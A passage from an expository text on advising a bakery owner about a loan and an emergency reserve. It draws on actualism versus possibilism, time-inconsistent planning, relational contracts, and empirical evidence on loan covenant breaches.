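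On their view, the answer depends on which options are being compared, and *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that this depends on the question. If the owner asks for the best plan for her business, the answer is to expand and hold the reserve, but if she asks whether to sign today, the answer is no. An agent must also distinguish between the alternatives to signing. Suppose that without the bank loan she would open the shop on credit cards, which would be worse. Comparing the loan with no loan then favours the loan, even if a market stall that needs no borrowing would be better than both. The agent should list the stall as a separate option.

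Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him. Since he *could* play games and still give, possibilists have to accept that he may play. By the same reasoning, the owner does not need a separate account, because she could hold the $60,000 in her current one. Possibilism therefore gives her no reason to take precautions against her own future choices, which is a serious defect in a guide for advisers.

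### Views in between

Douglas Portmore's *securitism* counts a course of action as an option only if the person can secure it now, which roughly means that some intention she could reasonably form today would lead her to carry it out. Suppose two owners would both spend the reserve. One plans to buy a delivery van with it, but if she decided today to hold the money, she would do so. On this view, she ought to expand and hold it. The other sincerely intends to hold it but will spend it in the eighth month whatever she decides today, so she ought not to expand.

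Critics object that securitism still allows people to escape obligations through bad character. Its limitation for an adviser is that the agent still has to predict how the owner with the secret plan will respond, since she will lose $70,000 unless the advice changes her mind. But securitism does suggest a good question to ask her: what would make today's decision last until the eighth month?

Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". The moral "ought" follows possibilism. The practical "ought", as Timmerman explains, takes a person's shortcomings into account, so in this sense she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. The owner may deserve criticism for being untrustworthy with $60,000, but she asked the agent what to do about the loan, and that question calls for the practical "ought".

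Possibilists can also advise her not to expand, though less directly. Fred Feldman pointed out that advisers, too, ought to do the best they can. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. Likewise, if the owner will spend the reserve whatever the agent says, the best the agent can do is to talk her out of the loan. But Feldman accepted that such advice is false, since by his own theory she ought to expand. An AI agent that aims to be honest therefore needs a truthful way to advise her.

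### A conditional that both sides can accept

"If you will not hold the reserve, do not expand" is a better candidate. Its logic is surprisingly difficult, as Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his example in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
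3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four statements could easily be true together. But the first two seem to imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two that he ought not to. The bakery case has the same structure, with holding the reserve in place of going and expanding in place of telling the neighbours. The owner ought to hold the reserve and, if she does, to expand. If she won't hold the reserve, she ought not to expand, and in fact she won't hold it.

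A possibilist reasons from the first pair of sentences and an actualist like Jackson from the last pair. Loewer and Belzer note in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that logicians have proposed two quite different kinds of conditional obligation to deal with the paradox, each capturing only part of how "ought" works. Saint Croix and Thomason argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how an unconditional "ought" depends on context.

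The agent doesn't have to wait for a solution. Kiesewetter, in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, distinguishes two readings of such a conditional, using John Broome's example of someone who should take a day off to see the doctor but would spend it at home worrying. Applied to the owner, they are:

- **Narrow:** if she will not hold the reserve, then she ought not to expand.
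- **Wide:** she ought to make sure that, if she will not hold the reserve, she does not expand.

On the narrow reading, once the agent knows that she will spend the money, it can conclude that she ought not to expand. Actualists accept this. On the wide reading, she must not both expand and spend the money, so she can comply either by keeping the reserve or by not expanding. Kiesewetter, a possibilist, accepts only the wide reading.

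Stephen White objected that the wide reading is trivial. If the bakery owner ought to hold the reserve, then she already ought to make the conditional true by holding it, and the harm from expanding and spending plays no part in explaining why. Kiesewetter replies, among other things, that the harm explains why avoiding the combination matters more than achieving the best result. In the bakery example, an owner who stays as she is misses a gain of $30,000, while one who expands and spends the reserve ends up $100,000 worse off than she could have been. This reply seems right, and it is enough to support the advice.

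So an agent can honestly give the conditional advice whichever theory is correct. But the owner has to judge whether the "if" applies to her, and she may be sure that it doesn't. If the agent thinks she has a 64 percent chance of holding the reserve and needs at least a 70 percent chance, it has to tell her that too.

### Planning for a change of mind

An owner who knows herself well can do this calculation without an adviser. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that someone who is free to reconsider a spending plan generally won't follow it, even if everything turns out as expected, because the weight she gives to a benefit depends on how far away it is.

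Suppose a van bought a year from now would be worth 10 to the owner when she buys it, while keeping the money would give her security worth 13 two years from now. She weights immediate benefits at 1, those a year away at 0.6 and those two years away at 0.5. Today she values the van at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the security at 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so she plans to keep the money. A year later she values the van at 10 and the security at 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, so she buys the van, although she has learned nothing new and her circumstances haven't changed.

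Strotz proved that this kind of reversal disappears only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion each year. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, security scores higher both today (8.32 to 8) and a year later (10.4 to 10). Shefrin (2025) describes a related inconsistency, in which people plan which risks they will take if things go badly, then change their minds once things have gone badly. An owner who intends to close the new shop if it loses money for six months may decide in the sixth month to keep it open.

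Strotz describes two strategies for someone who foresees a reversal. With *consistent planning*, she rejects any plan she won't carry out and picks the best of the rest. This is close to actualism applied to oneself, and it would lead the owner to turn down the loan or take a smaller one. With *precommitment*, she removes the later choice or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. If precommitment works, the dispute between possibilists and actualists no longer matters for her, because she will carry out the best plan.

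Strotz thought people would precommit more often if they knew what the future held. The owner doesn't know either, and money she can't spend on a van may also be unavailable when she needs it for wages. She could keep $15,000 in her current account and put the other $45,000 in one that requires a month's notice for withdrawals. Even if she opened that account only because the agent asked, the notice period would still delay her spending the money.

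An agent has some reason to prefer the plan an owner makes today over her wish for a van next year. Strotz suggested that people judge well between future dates as long as none of them is close, and she makes her plan before the van is on offer. This reason is weaker if she later learns that her old van is about to break down. Siding with the earlier plan may also seem presumptuous, since she will know more next year, and Strotz admitted that he could not say whether a person's earlier or later wishes should count.

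### Whether prediction is disrespectful

The owner may object that she gave her word and the agent replied with a percentage. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* gives the classic account of what might be wrong with that. People normally take a *participant attitude* to each other, which includes gratitude, resentment and taking someone at her word. They can also take an *objective attitude*, in which they see the other person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". An agent that forecasts whether the owner will keep her promise seems to have moved from the participant attitude to the objective one.

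The philosopher Berislav Marušić takes the argument further in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013). People often promise things that they have good evidence they may not do, such as staying married for life or giving up smoking. Marušić defends such promises on the grounds that keeping them is up to the person who makes them. When the owner asks herself whether she will hold the reserve, she should answer by deciding, based on her reasons for holding it. If she looked up how many owners fail and announced that she would probably spend the money, she would be treating her own choice as something outside her control.

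This is a good account of how she should think while she decides, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to share her confidence. If her belief that she will hold the reserve is reasonable, that is because she can make it true by deciding to hold it, which the agent can't do.

A defender of trust could answer that her husband can't make it true either, yet he may believe her because she gave him her word. He would be right to feel that the failure rate of small businesses was irrelevant. But he has a long relationship with her, shares the loss if she fails and is entitled to be angry about it. None of this is true of the agent, and if it trusts her wrongly, she bears the loss. She also came to it for an independent opinion, and she learns nothing if it adopts her view of herself.

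Strawson accepted that people can sometimes look at ordinary adults objectively, for instance as an aid to policy. In *The Objective Attitude*, Sommers defends that attitude more broadly, arguing that it is compatible with parts of the attitudes people usually contrast with it. An agent can estimate a person's chances and still care how things go for her.

Much of the disrespect comes from hiding the prediction. An agent that expects her to fail and recommends a smaller loan without saying why is managing her in the way Strawson described. If it instead tells her that she spent her savings in two of the last three years, she can reply that both times she was replacing a broken oven, and that the oven is now new. She could not have given the agent this reason to change its estimate if it had kept the estimate to itself.

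### Saying it out loud

A forecast about a person can change what she does. In the guilt model from the promise experiments, people keep their word partly because they think someone is counting on it, so if an agent says it doesn't expect her to hold the reserve, she might become less likely to. She might also take the doubt as permission not to. But Strotz's planner takes precautions only because she has learned to distrust her future conduct, and she could learn this sooner from someone else's doubt. Neither theory establishes which effect is larger.

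In the bakery example, the owner ends up $100,000 better off if she holds the reserve than if she spends it, so each percentage point on her chance of holding it is worth $1,000 to her if she expands. Suppose a blunt remark lowers that chance from 64 to 60 percent and she signs anyway. The remark costs her $4,000 on average. If the same doubt instead leads her to open the account with a notice period, and this raises her chance to 80 percent, she gains $16,000 on average and the loan becomes worth taking.

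The agent should therefore raise any doubt about her willpower before she signs, when she can still borrow less, lock up part of the money or walk away, and it should suggest what she can do about it. By the eighth month, when she has drawn the loan and the van is for sale, she can do less with a low estimate of her willpower. A reminder of what the reserve is for would probably help her more.

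## When people keep promises that nobody can enforce

When the van is for sale, the owner may still leave the reserve alone simply because she said she would, just as many students in the promise experiments kept their word. She is more likely to do so if she would lose something later by breaking her promise. Economists have worked out how large that later loss has to be, which explains why a promise can hold for years and then fail in the first bad winter.

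### What contracts leave out

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) explains why people often can't put a promise in a contract that a court will enforce. Ideally, a 1980 contract between IBM and Microsoft would have covered what to do if the internet took off, but nobody could have drafted that clause at the time. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves out some things that could happen. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of such contracts in the 1980s. Its main idea is that people who can't agree in advance what to do in every case can still agree on who will decide.

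Other clauses are left out of contracts because no court could apply them. Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2018), in *The Value of Relational Contracts in Outsourcing*, describe how large US airlines hire independent regional carriers to fly some of their routes. When bad weather forces an airport to ration landing slots, the large airline wants its partner to give up a slot or delay a flight, at the partner's expense. Nobody could list every combination of storms and strikes in advance, and a judge could hardly tell whether a crew had cleared a plane promptly. The partners cooperate anyway. On one day in February 2016, American Airlines gave up slots 195 times at New York's three airports, and only 16 of those slots went to airlines outside its own group and its partners. In return for a partner's cooperation, the large airlines count the flights it cancelled for them towards the yearly minimum the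 partner has to fly to earn its fee.

Even a carefully drafted contract leaves room for *moral hazard*, which arises when one person's conduct can hurt another who can't fully observe it. The economist Bengt Holmström published a classic analysis of it in 1979. The usual remedy is to pay for results. In Hart's example, a man hired to sell silverware door to door might sit in his car listening to music, so his employer pays him for each set he sells. A bank could likewise cut the owner's interest rate for each quarter that a statement shows $60,000. An AI agent has nothing to pay her with, but it can suggest that she ask the bank for such a clause.

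### Weighing the gain against the relationship

A promise that nobody can enforce can still hold if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the basic rule that each party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now is greater than the expected present value of carrying on.

Suppose that $50,000 of the bakery's reserve comes from the owner's flour supplier, who also gives her discounts worth $10,000 a year. They agreed verbally that she could hold the money for as long as she stays in business and keeps it in the account. Because nothing is in writing, he has little hope of recovering it in court. If she spends it on herself, she gains $50,000 but permanently loses the discounts.

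Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, derive the condition for keeping such a promise from three amounts. The owner receives *C* in each year that both sides cooperate, *D* in the year she cheats, and *P* in every year after that. She gives next year's money a weight of δ (delta) compared with this year's, the following year's a weight of δ², and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise for good is therefore worth *C* + δ*C*/(1 − δ) to her, and breaking it is worth *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Rearranging shows that she does at least as well by keeping it when

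*D* − *C* ≤ δ(*C* − *P*)/(1 − δ)

The left side is what she gains at once by breaking the promise. On the right, *C* − *P*, usually written *v*, is what the relationship is worth to her each year, so the largest immediate gain she will give up to keep the promise is δ*v*/(1 − δ). With *v* at $10,000 and δ at 0.9, that limit is 9 × $10,000, or $90,000, so she does not take the supplier's $50,000. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson proved in 1989 that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for an agreement to be self-enforcing, and Jonathan Levin extended the result in 2003 to cases with moral hazard.

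An AI agent can't apply this pressure itself. If the owner loses nothing in later years by disappointing the agent, *v* is zero, and so is the limit. When the whole reserve is her own money, no supplier can walk away either, and *v* is only what she gets each year from having the reserve. But an agent can rely on a relationship between other people if it knows roughly what each of them would lose.

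Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if customers can judge quality only after buying. They assumed that every customer hears at once about any cheating and never comes back. Even then, a firm whose price only just covers its costs will cheat, because it has no future profits to lose. Customers have to keep paying it somewhat more than that to make honesty worthwhile. Klein and Leffler found the same idea in Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals. So if a builder offers to fit out a shop at cost and expects no more work from its owner, the owner's AI agent has less reason to believe his completion date than that of a builder who earns a good margin from her every year.

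In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010), the future loss from breaking a promise counts only in proportion to the chance that the other side detects the breach. If the supplier has an even chance of learning that his money is gone, the owner's expected loss falls from $90,000 to $45,000, so she spends the $50,000. She keeps her promise only if his chance of finding out is at least 56 percent. The agent can suggest that she send him a quarterly statement, which would strengthen her promise without involving the agent.

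### Why promises fail in bad times

The weight δ depends on both the owner's patience and how likely she thinks the bakery is to survive, since she will receive the future money only if it does. Suppose she would give next year a weight of 0.9 if she were sure of still being in business, but a downturn leaves her thinking that the bakery has only a 78 percent chance of surviving each year. Her δ falls to about 0.7, and the largest temptation she will resist falls from $90,000 to about $23,300, so she now takes the $50,000.

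She doesn't have to be that pessimistic. The limit drops below $50,000 once δ is less than 0.83, and a 7 or 8 percent risk of closing each year is enough to lower δ that far. Her character doesn't have to change, and she may have been sincere when she shook hands.

The other terms tend to move in the same direction. In a slump she buys less flour, so the discounts are worth less to her. If *v* drops to $6,000 while δ is 0.7, the limit is only $14,000. She also has more urgent uses for the cash. Hart describes an argument by Michael Jensen and William Meckling that heavy debt encourages gambling. An owner close to failure might put the reserve into one last promotion, because success would save the bakery, while lenders would bear most of the loss if the promotion failed. A personal guarantee weakens this motive, since she could also lose her house.

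The same reasoning applies to her own money. A reserve protects the business in later months, so she has less reason to keep one if she doubts the business will survive that long. She may withdraw the money early in the slump for something other than the loan, leaving none for later instalments. This is a reason to expect lower compliance in a slump than in ordinary years, as the reference-class example assumed.

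Gil and colleagues found evidence of this pattern among the airlines. They estimated the value of each partnership before the 2008 crisis from the largest sacrifice the regional carrier might have had to make for it, which would come if bad weather struck all its routes at once. After the crisis began, routes in the more valuable partnerships were more likely to stay with the same carrier. Between 2003 and 2006, when there was no such shock, the value of the partnership made no difference. The estimate is indirect, because it assumes that carriers would have made those sacrifices only for a relationship worth at least as much. But the contrast between the two periods matches the theory's prediction, and it means that several quiet years are little evidence of whether a promise will be kept in a crisis.

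Some people knowingly make promises that will fail when conditions are bad. Malcomson describes a model by Garey Ramey and Joel Watson in which a firm invests so little in a relationship that it breaks down in bad conditions. This can be the firm's best choice if bad conditions are unlikely enough, because a relationship that could survive them would cost more than it was worth. This reasoning doesn't apply to an emergency reserve, which has little purpose except in bad conditions.

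### When good times are the danger

The temptation to break a promise can also be strongest when business is going well. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello, 2019) studies mills that agree before the harvest to sell coffee to foreign buyers, and borrow against those contracts. If a contract fixes the price and the world price then jumps, the mill can earn more by selling to someone else, and courts rarely get involved.

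Blouin and Macchiavello studied 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries. When the world price unexpectedly rose by 10 percent, defaults rose by almost 3 percentage points on fixed-price contracts, but not on contracts where the price moved with the market. To rule out the possibility that mills failed to deliver because farmers were charging more for their beans, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at price jumps after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers. Fixed-price shipments due in the week after a jump were about 12 percentage points more likely to end in default than those due the week before. They estimate that between 42 and 59 percent of defaults on fixed-price contracts came from mills that could have delivered and chose not to.

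So an agent has to ask when a particular promise will be hardest to keep. The owner may be most tempted by the van in a good year, when she has deliveries to make, and by the supplier's money in a bad one. The coffee trade also suggests a remedy, which is to make the promise easier to keep. A contract whose price follows the market gives the mill no reason to switch buyers, although it leaves the mill exposed if prices fall. Letting the owner use the reserve for instalments that the takings don't cover similarly helps her keep her promise in a slump.

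Another remedy is to reduce the temptation to cheat. Macchiavello and Morjaria studied Kenyan growers who promise roses to foreign buyers but could sell them at the Dutch flower auction instead. Buyers can cheat too, by claiming that the roses arrived in poor condition and refusing to pay. Growers are most tempted around Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40 percent higher than in an average week. A relationship that survives that week must be worth at least as much as the roses would have fetched at auction. On this basis, Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate that the average relationship is worth 384 percent of a week's trade. The quantities traded around Valentine's Day were also consistent with growers and buyers having limited their trade so that cheating would not be worth losing the relationship.

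An agent can use this study to judge a promise by asking about the largest temptation the promisor has already resisted. If the owner left the supplier's money alone last winter while she was $30,000 short, the relationship was probably worth at least that much to her. The agent could also use the study to strengthen her promise, by suggesting that she keep $20,000 of his money where she can withdraw it alone and put the other $30,000 in an account that also needs his signature. The $20,000 is below her limit of $23,300 even in the downturn.

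### Checking only the bad reports

A lender could inspect a borrower's books every month, but inspections cost money. Robert Townsend in the late 1970s, and Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig in 1985, analysed contracts for a firm whose owner alone knows its profits unless someone pays to reveal them. In this approach, called *costly state verification*, the lender checks only when the borrower reports that she can't pay in full.

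Suppose the bakery owes the bank $100,000 this year and an inspection costs $8,000. If the owner pays in full, the bank doesn't need to know whether the bakery made $110,000 or $200,000. If she says she can't, the bank inspects the books and takes whatever it finds, up to $100,000. She therefore gains nothing by pretending she can't pay, and in most years nobody has to pay for an inspection.

However, the bank may prefer not to inspect. An owner who has the full amount could claim not to have it and offer $92,000 to settle. An inspection would bring in at most $92,000, which is $100,000 less the $8,000 cost of inspecting, so the bank has no reason to refuse. Once borrowers realise this, the threat of inspection no longer deters them from lying.

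An adviser who copied the method for the reserve, asking how things are going and requesting a statement only if the answer is bad, would fail for a different reason. When the owner tells the bank that she can pay, she proves it by paying, but when she tells the agent that the reserve is intact, the agent has only her word. It would be checking only the people who had already admitted a problem. It would have to ask for statements after good reports too, and she could refuse. The agent can rely on the bank's right to inspect to protect the bank's money, but the bank has no reason to check on her savings while she is paying on time.

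### Who decides when things go wrong

If people can't settle every future decision in a contract, they can agree to hand over control when certain things happen. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models an entrepreneur with no money of his own and an investor who cares only about money. The entrepreneur also cares about *private benefits*, such as the satisfaction of running the business, which he can't share with the investor.

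Hart explains the model with a project that an entrepreneur and an investor could close early. The entrepreneur receives 10 percent of the project's cash flow, and the investor receives the rest. Keeping it open also gives the entrepreneur private benefits worth $100. If staying open would lose $200, the project should close, because the loss is larger than those benefits. The investor would close it, but the entrepreneur would not, since closing saves him only $20 and costs him $100. If staying open would lose only $80, the project should continue. The entrepreneur would keep it open, while the investor would close it to avoid her $72 share of the loss. The best contract therefore gives the investor control in situations like the first and the entrepreneur control in situations like the second, as long as the investor can expect to get her money back.

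Real contracts often look like this. Hart reports a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors could gain control of the board or a majority of the votes if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and founders gained more control as their companies did better. The theory doesn't require control to shift in bad times, since a founder could also become the wrong person to run a company because it had grown so successful. Hart suggests that founders wouldn't work as hard for success if it cost them their position. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result needs an additional condition, so it is safer to treat their model as an explanation of why people share control in this way than as proof that they always should.

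Loan covenants work on the same principle. *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Ebsim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) models large US companies with covenants on their debt. In the model, shareholders prefer managers to be in charge when a company is far from a breach and lenders to be in charge when it is close, because lenders stop managers from spending money on unproductive growth.

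An adviser can't take control of the business, but it can take the bank's control into account. An agent that counts on the bank to restrain the owner should remember that the bank would use its control to protect its loan. Like the investor in Hart's example, it might close a shop that the owner would be right to keep. The owner can also arrange a transfer of control for her own benefit. For example, if the balance falls below $30,000, every further withdrawal could need her business partner's signature. She gives up no control unless the balance falls that low, and then someone less attached to the new shop has a say.

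### Threats that would hurt the lender too

Suppose the owner still owes $380,000 when she breaches the covenant, and the bank could get $250,000 by calling in the loan and selling the collateral. The bank thinks that if it waits, she has a 70 percent chance of recovering and repaying everything. If she fails, the collateral will by then bring in only $200,000. Leaving interest aside, waiting is worth an average of 0.7 × $380,000 + 0.3 × $200,000, or $326,000, which is $76,000 more than the bank would get by carrying out its threat.

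On these figures, the bank gains from calling in the loan only if it puts her chance of recovery below about 28 percent. By then the threat is too late to change much of what she does. If she can work this out in advance, she has less reason to fear the penalty, even though the contract allows it. Economists call the bargaining that follows *renegotiation*. It usually leaves both sides better off than if the bank had insisted on its rights, but the prospect of it weakens the original promise.

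The threat still has some force, because the owner would lose even more than the bank if the bakery closed. Ebsim and colleagues note that lenders use the threat to win concessions when they excuse a breach. The owner should therefore expect a breach to bring new conditions and perhaps a fee. An agent judging how far the covenant will restrain her should consider those likely consequences rather than the loss of the whole business.

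Who can afford to bargain also matters. In Hart's example, suppose the entrepreneur has control and wants to continue a project that will lose $200. The investor can pay him to close it, and any sum between $80 and $180 leaves both of them better off. Now suppose the investor has control and wants to close a project that will lose only $80. The entrepreneur would pay up to $92 to keep it open, and the investor would accept $72, but he has no money and can't hand over his job satisfaction instead. A bakery owner who has spent her reserve is in much the same position when she asks the bank for more time.

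Forgiveness weakens informal promises as well. The $90,000 limit applies only if the supplier withdraws his discounts permanently. But he may relent, because he loses a good customer if she takes her business elsewhere. If he restores the discounts after one year, breaking the promise costs her only $9,000 in today's terms. He would have to withhold them for eight years before her loss outweighed a $50,000 gain. Before relying on such a relationship, an agent should ask how the supplier has treated other customers who broke their promises to him.

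### Where the theory fits households and small firms badly

Klein and Leffler assume that news of cheating reaches every customer. A whole neighbourhood will soon know if a bakery sells stale bread, but hardly anyone learns that its owner has spent her savings, or that a family has run up its credit cards again after promising not to. Reputation therefore protects promises about what a business sells much better than promises about its savings.

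The theory also assumes that managers place no value on honesty in itself, so it is too pessimistic about some people. Malcomson describes a 2004 experiment by Martin Brown and colleagues in which people performed much better when they dealt with the same partner repeatedly. Performance did not drop to the minimum even in the last round, when they had no future dealings left to protect. But Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that people in laboratory games cooperate far less often than the condition would allow, since a player who expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too. An agent can therefore use the condition to identify weak promises, but not to estimate how likely a promise that meets it is to be kept.

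The formula also assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate, but many give extra weight to the present, as in Strotz's account of changing plans. If the owner halves the value of everything in the future, on top of the usual discounting, her limit in good times falls from $90,000 to $45,000, and she spends the supplier's money even without a downturn. An owner who plans to retire soon also has fewer years of discounts to lose. Unlike a big company, which can outlast any one manager, a small bakery often closes when its owner stops working.

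The two sides also don't always know what the relationship is worth. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) studies an employer or buyer who privately knows how good its alternatives are. If it also sets the terms, it has a reason to understate those alternatives so that the other side trusts its promises of payment and works harder. It then has a reason to break those promises. The bakery's owner, for example, could hide a better offer from another flour mill and seem more dependent on her supplier than she is. Since an agent usually hears only her side, it could easily overestimate her dependence, just as the supplier could.

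Ebsim and colleagues note that creditors can't easily gain control when the borrower is a household. A bank can press a large company to replace its chief executive, but it can't appoint someone else to run a family's budget. Small businesses are often similar. The bakery's manager also owns it and guarantees its loan, and if she left, the bank might have no business to control.

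## How often loan covenants are breached and what follows

A bank can press the bakery owner to change her plans only after she breaches a covenant, so anyone advising her needs to know how often that happens and what the bank is likely to do next. The best records cover US public companies, which must disclose breaches in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Kinds of covenant

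An *affirmative covenant* requires the borrower to do something, such as insure the ovens or send the bank her accounts, while a *negative covenant* forbids something, such as taking on more debt. A financial covenant sets a limit on a figure from the accounts. It can be a maintenance covenant, like the bakery's coverage rule, or an *incurrence covenant*, which lenders test only when the borrower takes a particular step, such as buying another company.

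If the bank had put the bakery's ratio into an incurrence covenant on new debt, the owner would be in breach only if she borrowed more after losing a fifth of her cash flow to a supermarket.

An agent could apply this idea to the reserve. "Keep $60,000 for 36 months" works like a maintenance covenant, and one bad January can break it. "Don't buy equipment if that would take the reserve below $60,000" works like an incurrence covenant, so she could break it only by choice.

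Most research concerns financial covenants, but lenders are also giving up governance covenants, such as those that let them deal with the borrower's board. Hwang et al. (2024) found these covenants disappearing in a study of 7,638 loan agreements from the past decade.

### Breaches at public companies

Griffin and colleagues searched the SEC filings of 9,618 US companies outside the financial sector from 1997 to 2019, a total of 85,876 company-years. They counted a breach even if the lender had already waived it. The share of companies reporting a breach peaked at 18 percent in the 2001 recession, rose only modestly in the 2008 crisis and stayed near 5 percent from 2012.

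A company that stays in breach for several years is counted in each one. The owner would start out in compliance, so a better figure for her is the rate of new breaches, which counts only companies that had reported none in the previous four quarters. That rate averaged about 9 percent a year from 1997 to 2003 and less than 2 percent from 2012 to 2019. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one breach in three years is 25 percent at a yearly rate of 9 percent and 6 percent at a yearly rate of 2 percent.

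Breaches became rarer largely because lenders set fewer covenants and looser limits. The average loan had about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016. Lenders also left more slack, the distance between the borrower's figure at signing and the limit. For the tightest covenant in each loan, average slack grew from half a standard deviation of the borrower's figure to about one and a half.

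Griffin and colleagues considered two less innocent explanations. If companies had become better at manipulating their accounts, more of them should have reported ratios just inside the limit, but that didn't happen. Amendments also hadn't become more common, as they should have if lenders had begun rewriting loans before a breach could occur.

### True and false alarms

A breach does not always mean that a company is in trouble. Griffin and colleagues compare a covenant to a medical test, which can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. They counted each new breach as a true alarm if the lender responded by raising the interest rate, reducing the amount it would lend, demanding early repayment, or making the company sell assets or raise capital, and as a false alarm if the lender did none of these. They counted a missed case when a company went bankrupt within a year without having breached.

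The table shows their results for every 1,000 firm-years, with rounded figures.

| | In distress | Not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| New breach | 25 | 29 |
| No breach | 11 | 936 |

Lenders let 29 of 54 breaches pass without any important change to the loan. Companies breached covenants in 25 of the 36 cases of distress, or 69 percent, and in 3 percent of the other cases. As a sign of distress, a breach therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 23, far higher than that of any promise in the experiments. But distress is so rare that a company in breach is still slightly more likely to be healthy than in distress.

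The method probably makes covenants look better than they are. It counts a company as healthy if it struggled for years but survived without a breach, even though its lender might have wanted to step in. Griffin and colleagues tried three other measures of distress, including auditors' warnings that a company might not survive, and found similar trends. Their labels for companies in breach also look sensible. Companies labelled false alarms held more cash than those labelled true alarms, and their debts averaged 32 percent of assets, compared with 41 percent.

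The false-alarm rate, the share of healthy companies that breached covenants, fell from about 6 percent in the late 1990s to less than 0.5 percent in 2019. Covenants still caught about 75 percent of distressed companies until 2011, but only about half from 2012. Over the whole period, fewer false alarms account for 61 percent of the fall in breaches, less distress for 25 percent, and distressed companies that covenants no longer caught for the remaining 14 percent.

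Creditors seem to recover less when a company goes bankrupt without first reporting a breach. Griffin and colleagues studied 403 bankruptcies, about half of them at companies that had reported no breach in the year before. The average recovery was 54 percent, but creditors of those companies recovered about 10 percentage points less, a difference of $40,000 on a debt of $400,000. The gap remained after adjustments for the year, the industry and the kind of debt. The lack of warning may not fully explain it, though, because a company that collapses suddenly may both leave less for its creditors and fail before a quarterly test can detect a breach.

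### Setting the threshold

A stricter covenant detects more borrowers in trouble but also raises more false alarms. In Griffin and colleagues' model, the best threshold minimises the total cost of false alarms and missed cases.

Suppose a bank lends to 100 bakeries, 10 of which are heading for serious trouble. A false alarm costs $2,000 in accountants' fees and wasted time, and a missed case costs $20,000.

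| Required coverage | Troubled bakeries caught (of 10) | Healthy bakeries in breach (of 90) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 9 | 36 | $92,000 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 9 | $58,000 |
| 1.10 | 5 | 2 | $104,000 |

Loosening the requirement from 1.25 to 1.10 would avoid false alarms at 7 healthy bakeries, saving $14,000, but miss 3 more troubled ones, costing $60,000. Tightening it to 1.40 would catch one more troubled bakery, saving $20,000, but add 27 false alarms, costing $54,000. If each false alarm cost $10,000 instead of $2,000, 1.10 would be the cheapest requirement, at $120,000 against $130,000 for 1.25.

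When the threshold *t* can take any value, the best one satisfies

((1 − *d*) ÷ *d*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed case) = *f*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) ÷ *f*<sub>H</sub>(*t*)

Here *d* is the share of borrowers in distress, and *f*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) and *f*<sub>H</sub>(*t*) measure how common a reading of *t* is among distressed and healthy borrowers, respectively. The right side is the likelihood ratio for a borrower exactly at the limit. A condition is too strict if borrowers who just break it are so likely to be healthy that checking them costs more than it saves. It is too loose if borrowers who just meet it are so likely to be in distress that checking them would save more than it costs.

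Griffin and colleagues estimate that the left side rose from about 3 in 1997–2003 to about 30 in 2012–2019. Part of the increase came from a fall in distress, from 5.4 percent of firm-years to 1.8 percent. Their estimates imply that the rest came from a rise in the cost of a false alarm, from about 18 percent of the cost of a missed case to about 55 percent. One likely reason is that more loans had many lenders, which makes a loan harder to renegotiate. Griffin and colleagues also suspect that lenders grew too relaxed while interest rates were low.

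How often covenants are breached depends on what they measure as well as where the threshold is set. In the late 1990s, more than 15 percent of loans relied only on balance-sheet covenants, such as a minimum net worth. By 2019 almost none did, because lenders had moved to cash-flow measures, which seem to separate healthy from troubled borrowers better. In the model, better measures alone would have reduced new breaches from 8.9 percent of firm-years to 5.4 percent.

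The same reasoning supports the owner's plan to take stronger steps as her reserve falls. Stopping extra withdrawals at $45,000 does little harm if it proves a false alarm, while ringing the bank is more awkward and can wait until $30,000. The threshold for closing the new shop should be lower still. Many healthy bakeries would dip into their reserve at some point, so touching it at all is too strict a test of trouble. But if she waits until she misses an instalment, she may have no reserve left.

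### What a breach changes

Companies tend to cut back after a breach, but the poor results that led to the breach might have made them cut back anyway. Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant's threshold, a method called *regression discontinuity*. If the minimum coverage is 1.25, a bakery at 1.24 is about as healthy as one at 1.26, but only the first has given its bank the right to intervene.

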